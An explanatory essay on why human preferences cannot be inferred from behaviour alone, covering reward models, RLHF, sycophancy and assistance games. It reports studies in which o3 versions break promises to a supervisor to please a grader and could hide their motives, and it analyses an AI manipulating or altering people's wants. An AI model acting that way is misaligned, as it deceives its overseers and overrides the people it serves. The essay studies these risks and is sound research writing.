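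A more promising use of a scanner would be to get Daniel to exercise on a tired evening and measure how much he enjoys it. If a signal that normally accompanies pleasure is as strong as on rested evenings, his low expectations were wrong, which supports account A. A weak signal supports account B. Most people would find this convincing, and I think it should change the advice we give him, but the test assumes that the signal measures enjoyment and that enjoyment is what he wants from his evenings. If he hated the gym and went for the sake of his heart, the test would wrongly suggest that he didn't want to go.

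Armstrong suggests adding many assumptions about what the labels mean. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a part that changes with every new observation is unlikely to be a preference. With enough of these assumptions, perhaps only parts that clearly are preferences would fit them all. People would have to supply the assumptions, because the scan doesn't contain them.

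One reader thought a program might find the right division without such help. Hockey teams switch ends between periods, and the easiest way to describe the change is to keep each team's style of play the same and change the goal it attacks. A program that looked for short descriptions might therefore separate aims from methods. Armstrong replied that this division may seem simple to us only because we already have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wants to others, and that the question needs experiments. In the hockey example only the aims change, whereas Daniel's tiredness changes both his mood and his judgement, so it doesn't offer such a clean comparison.

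### Two reasons to call

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to illustrate the value and limits of looking inside an agent. Alice holds two kings, and the five shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house of three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only with the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs he could hold. Based on the cards alone, Alice has about a 99.9% chance of winning. But Bob has been betting very confidently.

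Alice can call, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing hands, or fold and give up the pot. She may want to win money, or she may want to attract Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Each of the following programs chooses to call. The figure for Bob's behaviour is invented.

| | Program for money | Program for love |
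|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | The cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Estimated chance that Alice wins, `P_win` | 99.9% | 20% |
| Rule | Call if `P_win` is above 50% | Call if `P_win` is below 50% |
| Action | Call | Call |

An observer can't tell from the call alone which Alice is playing, but apparently can by reading the program. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the names in the program mean what they seem to mean.

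If we rename `P_win` to `P_lose` in the second program, the computer does exactly the same thing as before, but the rule now reads "call if the chance of losing is below 50%". The program then describes Alice as wanting money and judging her chances from Bob's manner, which reverses her original motive.

We could check the name by playing many hands and seeing whether the number rises when Bob's cards are weak. If it does, it tracks Alice's chance of winning, and `P_win` is the better name. Neuroscientists label brain signals in much the same way. But this method assumes that Alice is a fairly good judge of Bob. If she consistently mistakes his bluffs for strength, a number that rises when his cards are weak could be her estimate of the chance that she will lose. We can rule this out if we follow Davidson's principle of charity and assume that people are mostly right, but here too we have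 to add that assumption to the data.

In philosophy, the *symbol grounding* problem is the question of how a symbol inside a system gets its meaning. It is harder to solve for brains than for programs, because a brain has no variable names to start from, and researchers must first decide which patterns of activity count as symbols.

Armstrong and Mindermann concede in a footnote that, in practice, we could find out what a human Alice wants by watching her play other hands, such as ones where she knows Bob's cards. If she calls when she is ahead and folds when she is behind, she is playing for money. This is good evidence to anyone who assumes that Alice acts to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we make many such assumptions about other people before we start observing them.

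### If no part of the brain is a preference

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, asked under Armstrong's essay whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say it wouldn't, unless we also had a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. In a later exchange he asked what would follow if no part of an agent's algorithm corresponded to its preferences. The algorithm might contain only quantities a, b, c and d, with

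preferences = f(a, b, c, d)

where only the people looking at the agent ever calculate f.

Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, and added that people also interpret one another this way. The function f would then be part of a model in the observers' heads. They might find one version of f clearer or more useful than another, and after enough work on the definition, one version might even seem natural.

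There may be a fact about what someone wants even if no part of them is called "preference". A cup of tea has a temperature even though none of its molecules does, because temperature is a function of how all the molecules move. Physicists agree on that function because it predicts which way heat will flow. Two versions of f that correspond to accounts A and B would predict the same evenings for Daniel, so we can't use their predictions to choose between them. A complete brain model would give us very accurate inputs to f, but we would still have to choose f ourselves.

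### Can a few examples unlock the rest?

People have written a huge amount about what they want and where they go wrong, in novels, diaries, advice columns and psychology papers. An observer who knew how to interpret this writing would hardly need hand-made assumptions. Armstrong describes two possible outcomes of trying to use it.

In the optimistic scenario, programmers give a program a few labels, such as that a particular case of anchoring is a bias or that people are at least weakly rational. From these, the program forms its own categories of preference, belief and bias, which turn out to be close to ours. It can then read a psychology paper as information about people's errors, rather than just as an example of a psychologist's behaviour, and can recognise lies, metaphors and exaggeration.

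In the pessimistic scenario, the categories overlap too much for a few examples to separate them. Some biases may be more like preferences than like other biases. Anchoring, for example, has almost the same form as a taste, whereas hindsight bias and racial bias resemble neither anchoring nor each other. The brain also reuses its machinery, as when moral ideas about purity draw on the emotion of disgust. The program would do well on cases close to its examples but make large mistakes elsewhere, and each correction would only slightly widen the range of cases it handles well.

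More reading may not help a program that lacks our background knowledge about people. Armstrong gives the example of a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Before using this as evidence of what people want, we would ask whether Herodotus wrote it, what he had lived through and how war has changed since. We would answer using what we already know about how experience shapes opinions. A program without that knowledge can't get it from the remark, and it would have the same problem with the next book.

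Armstrong stresses that greater intelligence would not solve this. Even AIXI would misclassify photographs if its labels were wrong or too few to settle the ambiguous cases. The program also cannot simply copy the human ability to read other people, because it would first have to find that ability among everything else the brain does. A few examples might or might not be enough to find it.

### What language models have learned

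Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the closest thing to a test of these scenarios. Developers train them on vast amounts of human writing, then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers. Armstrong anticipated something like this in 2020, when he noted that programmers might unintentionally supply the labels by correcting obvious mistakes.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave several models a task that psychologists had given to people. A stranger makes 47 choices between sets of sweets, always taking a set that includes sweet X, and the task is to rank the choices by how strongly they suggest that the stranger likes X. For example, taking X instead of two other sweets is better evidence than taking X when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, produced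 a ranking that had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The smallest model's correlation was 0.66. When the sets contained electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's correlation fell to 0.87.

The same models were much worse at predicting what people do. Liu and colleagues used nearly 10,000 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with the rational choice, the gamble with the higher average payoff, while GPT-4o's predictions of those choices correlated with it at 0.94. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what the people had done.

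Psychologists have found that people also interpret others as more rational than they are, so GPT-4o seems to have learned how we interpret choices, including our errors. The optimistic scenario requires this. But the sweets task tested only judgements of how much someone liked something, not whether they had made a mistake. A reader of behaviour who overestimates people's rationality will also tend to prefer account B of Daniel, and so leave him on the sofa.

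Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) report less encouraging evidence in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They told two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That preference doesn't show a liking for Tenits, because 12 of either currency is worth more than 11 of the other, but the models then favoured options that paid in Tenits. In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The more loss aversion a summary reported, the more the models showed in their own choices, even though the research described it as a bias.

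This resembles Armstrong's pessimistic program, which treats psychology papers as records of behaviour. But the wording of the experiments may explain part of the result. The researchers introduced the currency choices as examples of how people "treat them differently", which might have led a human reader to do the same. In the loss-aversion experiment, they told the models to answer using only the text provided. The results also cover only the models' choices, and a model can imitate a habit that it would correctly call an error if asked.

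I think the evidence favours the optimistic scenario for cases on which most people agree. The models agreed closely with human readers, generally more capable models agreed more closely, and both studies used models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. But neither study asked a model to sort a person's behaviour into wants and errors and then compared its answers with people's. Such a test would be most informative in unfamiliar situations, because the pessimistic scenario also predicts that models will succeed in ones similar to the labelled examples. People disagree about cases like the rude chocolate seller, so there is no single human judgement for a model to learn.

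### Inferring what an AI system wants

Engineers can inspect every number inside an AI system they built and run it in any situation they can simulate. This gives them almost complete access at Armstrong's first two levels, but they still lack the labels.

Asking the system is even less reliable than asking Daniel. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether language models could predict their own behaviour. The most advanced models were better than smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Training a model on records of its behaviour sometimes improved its predictions, but it also changed that behaviour.

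Researchers can instead watch what models choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between tasks and then carry them out. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain tasks, which makes preferences measurable but doesn't separate them from stable mistakes.

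*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits a model with both preferences and errors to the way language models played three games about sharing costs and resources. The errors could include short-sighted planning, repeating earlier moves and occasional random choices. Estimates from one game helped to predict play in the others, while preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not do so consistently. As with Alice and the donuts, the researchers chose the list of possible errors in advance.

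Even an observer who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system does whatever it believes will best achieve a known goal, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where the observer has watched it. Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Suppose that its goal is recovery and that two patients in five have healthy blood pressure. The hospital then wants to use it for patients whose blood pressure is healthy because of a second drug. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen:

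| Patients | Beliefs | Recover on treatment 0 | Recover on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients | Either | 40% | 60% |
| All with healthy blood pressure | First set | 20% | 80% |
| All with healthy blood pressure | Second set | 80% | 40% |

The system will choose treatment 1 for the new patients if it holds the first set of beliefs, and treatment 0 if it holds the second. The data show how the two in five patients with healthy blood pressure respond, and their better results with treatment 1 give it a 20-point advantage overall. Nobody has seen how the other three in five would respond if their blood pressure were healthy, and they could shift the result by up to 60 points either way. The system may therefore believe that treatment 1 is anything from 40 points worse to 80 points better than treatment 0. If healthy blood pressure had been more common, the range would have been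 narrower and might have ruled out one treatment. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, this observer is missing part of the policy, so watching the system treat the new patients would show which set of beliefs it has.

Some motives are hard to separate because they nearly always lead to the same action. During reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores a model's answers. A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for a high score will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates these motives by changing what the model believes.

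Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of these versions on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Another learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

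| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted something else. The two had to conflict because in earlier trials, where the documents described only one party's wishes, models inferred that the others must agree. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a certain style of code, concluded that the leaders would want to comply, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that changed its behaviour after reading only about the grader could have been trying to please users.

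Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the method has to assume that the model truly comes to believe the documents, that "grader" in the documents matches the model's own concept of a grader, and that the extra training changes nothing else that matters. They tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. The researchers also worry that a more capable model might notice that its beliefs were implanted and hide its motives.

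No experiment that changes a model's beliefs can rule out the double negation either, because a model that wanted to annoy the grader but reliably did the opposite of what it wanted would produce the same results. Højmark and colleagues largely avoid this problem by defining reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Measuring this is enough to warn developers that the late version's honesty depends on what it thinks earns a high score, but it doesn't show whether the model values the score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

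## What follows for AI systems that learn from human choices?

Developers can automatically check some qualities of a model's answers, such as whether code passes its tests, but not helpfulness or tact. For these they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two answers from a model. The developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, to these choices and train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

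Fitting a reward model means inferring a reward function from behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies. A rater who always picked the answer they liked less would leave the same record as a rater with the opposite tastes who always picked the answer they liked more. Developers exclude the first rater, and others who choose in unusual ways, by assuming a formula for how preferences lead to choices.

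### The assumption inside a reward model

The usual formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give in this form:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

Here r(y) is the score of answer y. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. Developers look for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

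Using one β for every choice assumes that people take equal care over all of them, as it did with Ruth's bicycle and pension fund. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that nobody can estimate β unless the reward is already known in some cases.

The formula also treats a habitual error as a preference, as it did with Ruth's evening bus. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a medical question, one accurate and slightly hedged, the other confidently worded and slightly wrong. The numbers in these two accounts of the rater are invented.

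| Account of the rater | Value of the cautious answer | Value of the confident answer | How much tone distorts the judgement | Picks the confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence misleads them | 1 | 0 | 1.5 in favour of confidence | 62% |
| They like confidence | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 62% |

The reward model scores the confident answer 0.5 higher in both cases, which is right only if the second account is true. Hiring more raters with the same weakness makes this estimate more precise but not more accurate. Careless raters do less damage, because picking at random on some questions shrinks the gap between two scores but doesn't reverse it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without reporting an experiment, that raters often do pick the confident, slightly wrong answer because it seems more complete.

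Training then magnifies the error. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of training that rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to:

(original probability of y) × exp(λ r(y))

λ measures how strongly training changes the model's answers. If the model originally gave each of the two medical answers half the time, after training it gives the confident one 62% of the time when λ is 1, 88% when λ is 4 and 99% when λ is 10. A weakness that tipped a modest majority of the raters' choices can therefore determine almost all of the model's answers.

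Shapira and colleagues mainly study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that gentle training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with the user get a higher average reward than those that correct the user. Such gaps were common in their experiments, and the models' behaviour shifted in every set-up. They propose a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. A developer who uses this penalty must already have decided that agreeing with a false belief is an error. That decision is easy to defend for questions of fact, but raters' choices alone couldn't show whether they wanted to hear the truth.

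Raters' choices also depend on what they believe about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that changing participants' beliefs about a self-driving car's abilities significantly changed which videos of its driving they preferred. A rater who doubts that the car can overtake safely might prefer it to stay behind a lorry, and a reward model could treat this as a preference for slow driving.

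Some of the preferences developers try to measure may not exist until developers ask about them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare chatbot answers and explain their choices. On four trials each, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One praised the accuracy of a rejected answer that called Lucifer a planet. Wu concludes that the way developers ask for preferences partly shapes them. The swaps are limited evidence for this, because the second page didn't show the answers side by side, and people can choose between two unfamiliar texts for a good reason and later forget which they picked. But if Wu is right, some raters, like Joe in the cafeteria, have no settled preference for the reward model to recover.

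### What people compare when they judge behaviour

When people judge clips of behaviour that last several steps, developers also have to assume what those people are comparing. Most methods assume that people compare the total reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people compare regret instead.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each square it moves. One clip shows it moving two squares towards its destination, and another shows it moving two squares away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will have no preference between them. The regret is 0 in the first clip and 4 in the second, where the van has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back.

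To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves lost a point or two. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 50 people's preferences between short clips, 1,812 in total. They knew the reward function because they had taught it, so they could calculate how well each model predicted the choices.

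| Model | Average loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the clip people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward model, though neither predicted them closely. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often with about 18 to 90 preferences, while both models always did so with about 180 or more. These results slightly favour the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help it. Without those clips, the summed-reward model led to worse driving than moving at random.

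Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain why an algorithm can still work with the wrong model of how people judge. If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, the scores it learns measure how much worse each action is than the best one available, rather than its reward. The best action in every state scores 0 and the others score less, so a system that maximises these scores will still choose the best actions. But learned scores are never exact, and if the scores around some loop add up to more than zero, the system may go round it for ever. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is "not particularly harmful" once developers deal with this problem.

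That conclusion holds for the map on which people gave their preferences. The learned scores reflect which moves were best on that map, so if the destination changes, a system using them may still send the van to the old address. Ruth's altered reward function failed in the same way during the roadworks.

### Changing people to fit the model

Developers can try to make people behave more like the model of them, instead of improving the model. In 2026 Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same kind of delivery game. They showed some participants each clip's summed reward or regret, taught others to calculate it, and changed only the question for others. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Participants given a reworded question were asked either which path had "better immediate outcomes",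 to encourage them to judge by summed reward, or which "reflects better decision-making", to encourage them to judge by regret.

| Change | Target | People (changed / control) | Did choices move towards the target? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the calculation | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
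| Teach the calculation | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

In another version of the game, where tunnels led to random places, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved choices towards its target. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The control group's choices were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

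The "No" in the table shows that people's choices can follow a model more closely and still lead to a worse reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to what the summed-reward model leaves ambiguous. For example, a bonus added to every step would give the system a reason never to finish, but choices between equally long clips can't reveal that bonus.

Training raters to follow a known rule addresses the theorem, because if they really follow it, the observer knows their planner, which behaviour alone can't reveal. But checking whether people follow the rule requires knowing their reward function. The researchers could make this check because they had taught everyone the reward function. A developer can't, because what raters want is the very thing the developer is trying to find out.

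Someone also has to choose the rule. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average agreement was 4.2 with the summed-reward rule and 6.3 with the regret rule. For the summed-reward group, the researchers had replaced the question about preference with "which path has the highest score so far?" People answering that question are calculating a score, and the result may differ from what they would prefer. Neither rule would stop a rater from finding a confident answer more convincing than it should be. The method therefore moves part of the assumption from the algorithm into the instructions, where raters can at least see it and object.

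### When a system can change what people want

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people express their wants without changing the wants themselves. A system that gains from human approval might change the wants too. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the concern that such a system could manipulate its raters into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse an extreme version of this problem in Appendix B of their paper.

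Before Ruth does anything, the AI system chooses once whether to leave her alone or alter her so that she perfectly pursues a reward function Rᵃ that it selects. The alteration could be as mild as a manipulative advertisement or as extreme as coercive brain surgery. Ruth's policy includes what she would do after being altered, but that behaviour is consistent with more than one explanation. The alteration may have overridden her real wants, R, or given her new ones that she now pursues rationally.

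Suppose Ruth was rational to begin with, and the system gives the second account a small probability ε. If πᵃ is her altered policy, the expected rewards are:

Leave her alone: V\*_R

Alter her: ε V\*_Rᵃ + (1 − ε) V^πᵃ_R

As before, V\* is the most that any policy could collect. In this example, ε is 1%, totals range from 0 to 100, and Ruth collects 60 if the system leaves her alone.

| What the system does | Total by her old wants | Total by her new wants | Expected total |
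|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 60 | No new wants | 60 |
| Makes her want only to sit at home | 20 | 100 | 20.8 |
| Makes her want to hum all day, and otherwise live much as before | 59.8 | 100 | 60.2 |
| Makes her want to do exactly what she already does | 60 | 100 | 60.4 |

The system gains by making Ruth want something easy, as long as this barely interferes with what she wanted before. In the last row, the system gives her R_π, the reward function from the greedy pair. No alteration can do better, because both totals are at their maximum. By this calculation, the system gains from altering any rational person who doesn't already have the highest possible total.

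Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. Their reward functions have a maximum, so in this example the gain can't exceed 0.4. If new wants could be worth 10,000, the system would alter Ruth even if doing so left her with nothing she used to care about.

When a person is irrational, the system can gain by altering them without assuming any new wants. It can set Rᵃ equal to R and make the person pursue their own aims perfectly. Under account A, if Daniel is tired one evening in five, altering him gains 0.1 points per evening, or about 36 a year. If the system treats account A as certain, it can treat this gain as certain too.

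The calculation treats persuading Daniel to exercise the same as operating on his brain if both lead to the same evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". They define overriding someone's reward function as putting them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. This definition has no natural default, so failing to make Daniel perfectly rational counts as overriding him and the operation would not, which is the reverse of what most people would say.

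A better reward function for Daniel could take into account how he comes to exercise. If keeping his mind as it is matters more to him than 0.1 per evening, the system should leave him alone. But the system would then have to find out how much this matters to him, when it is also able to change how much it matters.

### Copying people

An imitator needs to learn only the policy, so the theorem isn't an obstacle. It has no incentive to alter Daniel, because it doesn't maximise anything on his behalf. But it also repeats his mistakes. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often don't behave as they would want a machine to, as when drivers take risks they wouldn't accept from an automatic car.

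A copy can still be useful if it is faster or cheaper than the person it imitates, although its judgement is no better. Developers can try to improve it by selecting which choices it copies. If they use only Daniel's rested evenings, the copy will exercise more often than he does, but they have then decided that his choices when tired are errors. Imitation avoids the normative assumption only if developers copy all of a person's choices.

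RLHF allows more improvement than imitating people's work, because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. The limit is then the quality of their judgement.

### Learning narrow tasks

Researchers distinguish *ambitious* value learning, the attempt to learn everything a person cares about, from *narrow* value learning, the attempt to learn what the person wants in a limited task. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that reward learning suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. For example, a courier can trade minutes against fuel, but someone choosing between honesty and loyalty to a friend may have no common scale for comparing them.

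The theorem still applies to narrow tasks. Ruth's commute is about as narrow as a task can be, and her policy fits every possible reward function. But the necessary assumptions are easier to believe when the task is narrow. With a delivery, for example, people usually know what they want, and everyone can see whether the parcel arrived. A wrong inference also does limited damage.

Developers can also restrict the assumption to part of the behaviour. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) describes a method for recommending posts that treats likes, clicks and replies as unreliable evidence of what people value. The method makes a strong assumption about only one rare signal, such as pressing "don't show me this", and uses that signal to learn how to interpret the others. If people often reject the kind of post they also click on, the system can learn that those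 clicks don't show approval. Milli's team applied the method to millions of Twitter users.

Someone still has to decide what a narrow task includes. A feed might show a user only posts they value and still keep them awake until two in the morning. If the task doesn't include sleep, the lost sleep doesn't count against the feed. Omissions like this are tolerable in a route planner but serious in an assistant that organises someone's life.

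### Staying uncertain and asking

In an *assistance game*, a system starts unsure of a person's reward function, treats what the person does as evidence about it, and tries to maximise the reward it expects the person to get. Milli points out that such a system still needs a model of how people's actions relate to their rewards. The thesis offers one that treats comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and use of the off switch as roughly rational choices from a set of options. Under this model, if someone panics and switches a robot off, the robot should infer that what it was about to do had a very low reward. A robot that modelled this person as prone to panic would infer much less.

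Uncertainty alone doesn't make a system cautious. Suppose an assistant gives accounts A and B of Daniel's evenings equal probability. Sending him to the gym on a tired evening gains 0.5 if A is true and loses 0.1 if B is true, an average gain of 0.2. The assistant will leave him on the sofa only if it gives A a probability below one in six, and observing him won't change that probability. Uncertainty can even make a system more dangerous, as when the 1% chance of new wants made altering a rational Ruth worthwhile.

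The assistant can ask Daniel whether to push him tonight, but his answer is more behaviour that it has to interpret. Its designers can instead tell it to do what he says, whether or not his answer reveals what he wants, so that it doesn't need to separate his wants from his errors. They still have to decide whether to ask him when he is rested or tired, and how to word the question. These choices are easier to defend than a theory of Daniel's errors, because he can understand them and change his answer. They also protect him from an unwanted operation, as long as the assistant can't manipulate his answer.

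### Written principles and negotiated norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers stop aligning AI systems with people's preferences. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as one obstacle to learning people's biases along with their preferences, but they mostly object to the idea that preferences represent what people value. In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, and the people affected should negotiate those standards. For example, an AI medical assistant might have to state its uncertainty honestly even if patients rate confident answers more highly.

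Developers already use written principles in some training methods. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one project that gave raters several rules and asked about each one separately, and another that used a language model to generate feedback from a list of rules.

Negotiated norms largely avoid the theorem, because an agreement can have authority without revealing what anyone privately wants. Two people can sign a contract that neither likes, and it still specifies what they must do. The drafters make the normative assumptions openly, so other people can dispute them.

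A system still has to interpret the text. A reader who assumes nothing about the people who wrote it can't rule out that they meant the opposite of what they wrote. Current language models wouldn't misread it that way, but "honest" and "harmful" leave room for real disagreement. Norms for a personal assistant would probably also require it to help people get what they want, which brings back the question of Daniel's evenings. The norms could include a rule for such cases, such as reminding him only if he has asked for reminders when rested. People would then have agreed on what the assistant should do without discovering which account of Daniel is true.

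### How much does this matter in practice?

Many engineers could reasonably say that the theorem has little effect on their work. Nobody builds a system without assumptions about people, and roughly correct assumptions often work well. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues got near-optimal driving from both models of preference once they had enough data, although one model fitted people's choices noticeably worse. When a reward model learns something undesirable, such as sycophancy, developers can notice and correct it without a general theory of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions will be sufficient, given enough data.

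Correcting errors as they appear is difficult because the usual tests may not reveal them. Wu trained reward models after deliberately reversing some of the raters' choices. Reversing 10% of the choices lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing half made the reward model useless for picking good answers, yet the scores of the answers it picked kept rising as it chose from larger sets.

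A consistent bias is even harder to detect than random reversals. Developers usually test a reward model on choices held out of its training data, but the same kind of rater made those choices too. If raters are biased towards confident answers, a reward model that has learned this bias will pass the test more easily than one that scores answers by their accuracy. To detect the bias, developers need a standard other than the raters' choices, such as medical facts or whether a parcel arrived. The practical view is therefore least convincing where no such standard exists, as with an assistant that is supposed to judge better than Daniel how he should spend his evenings.
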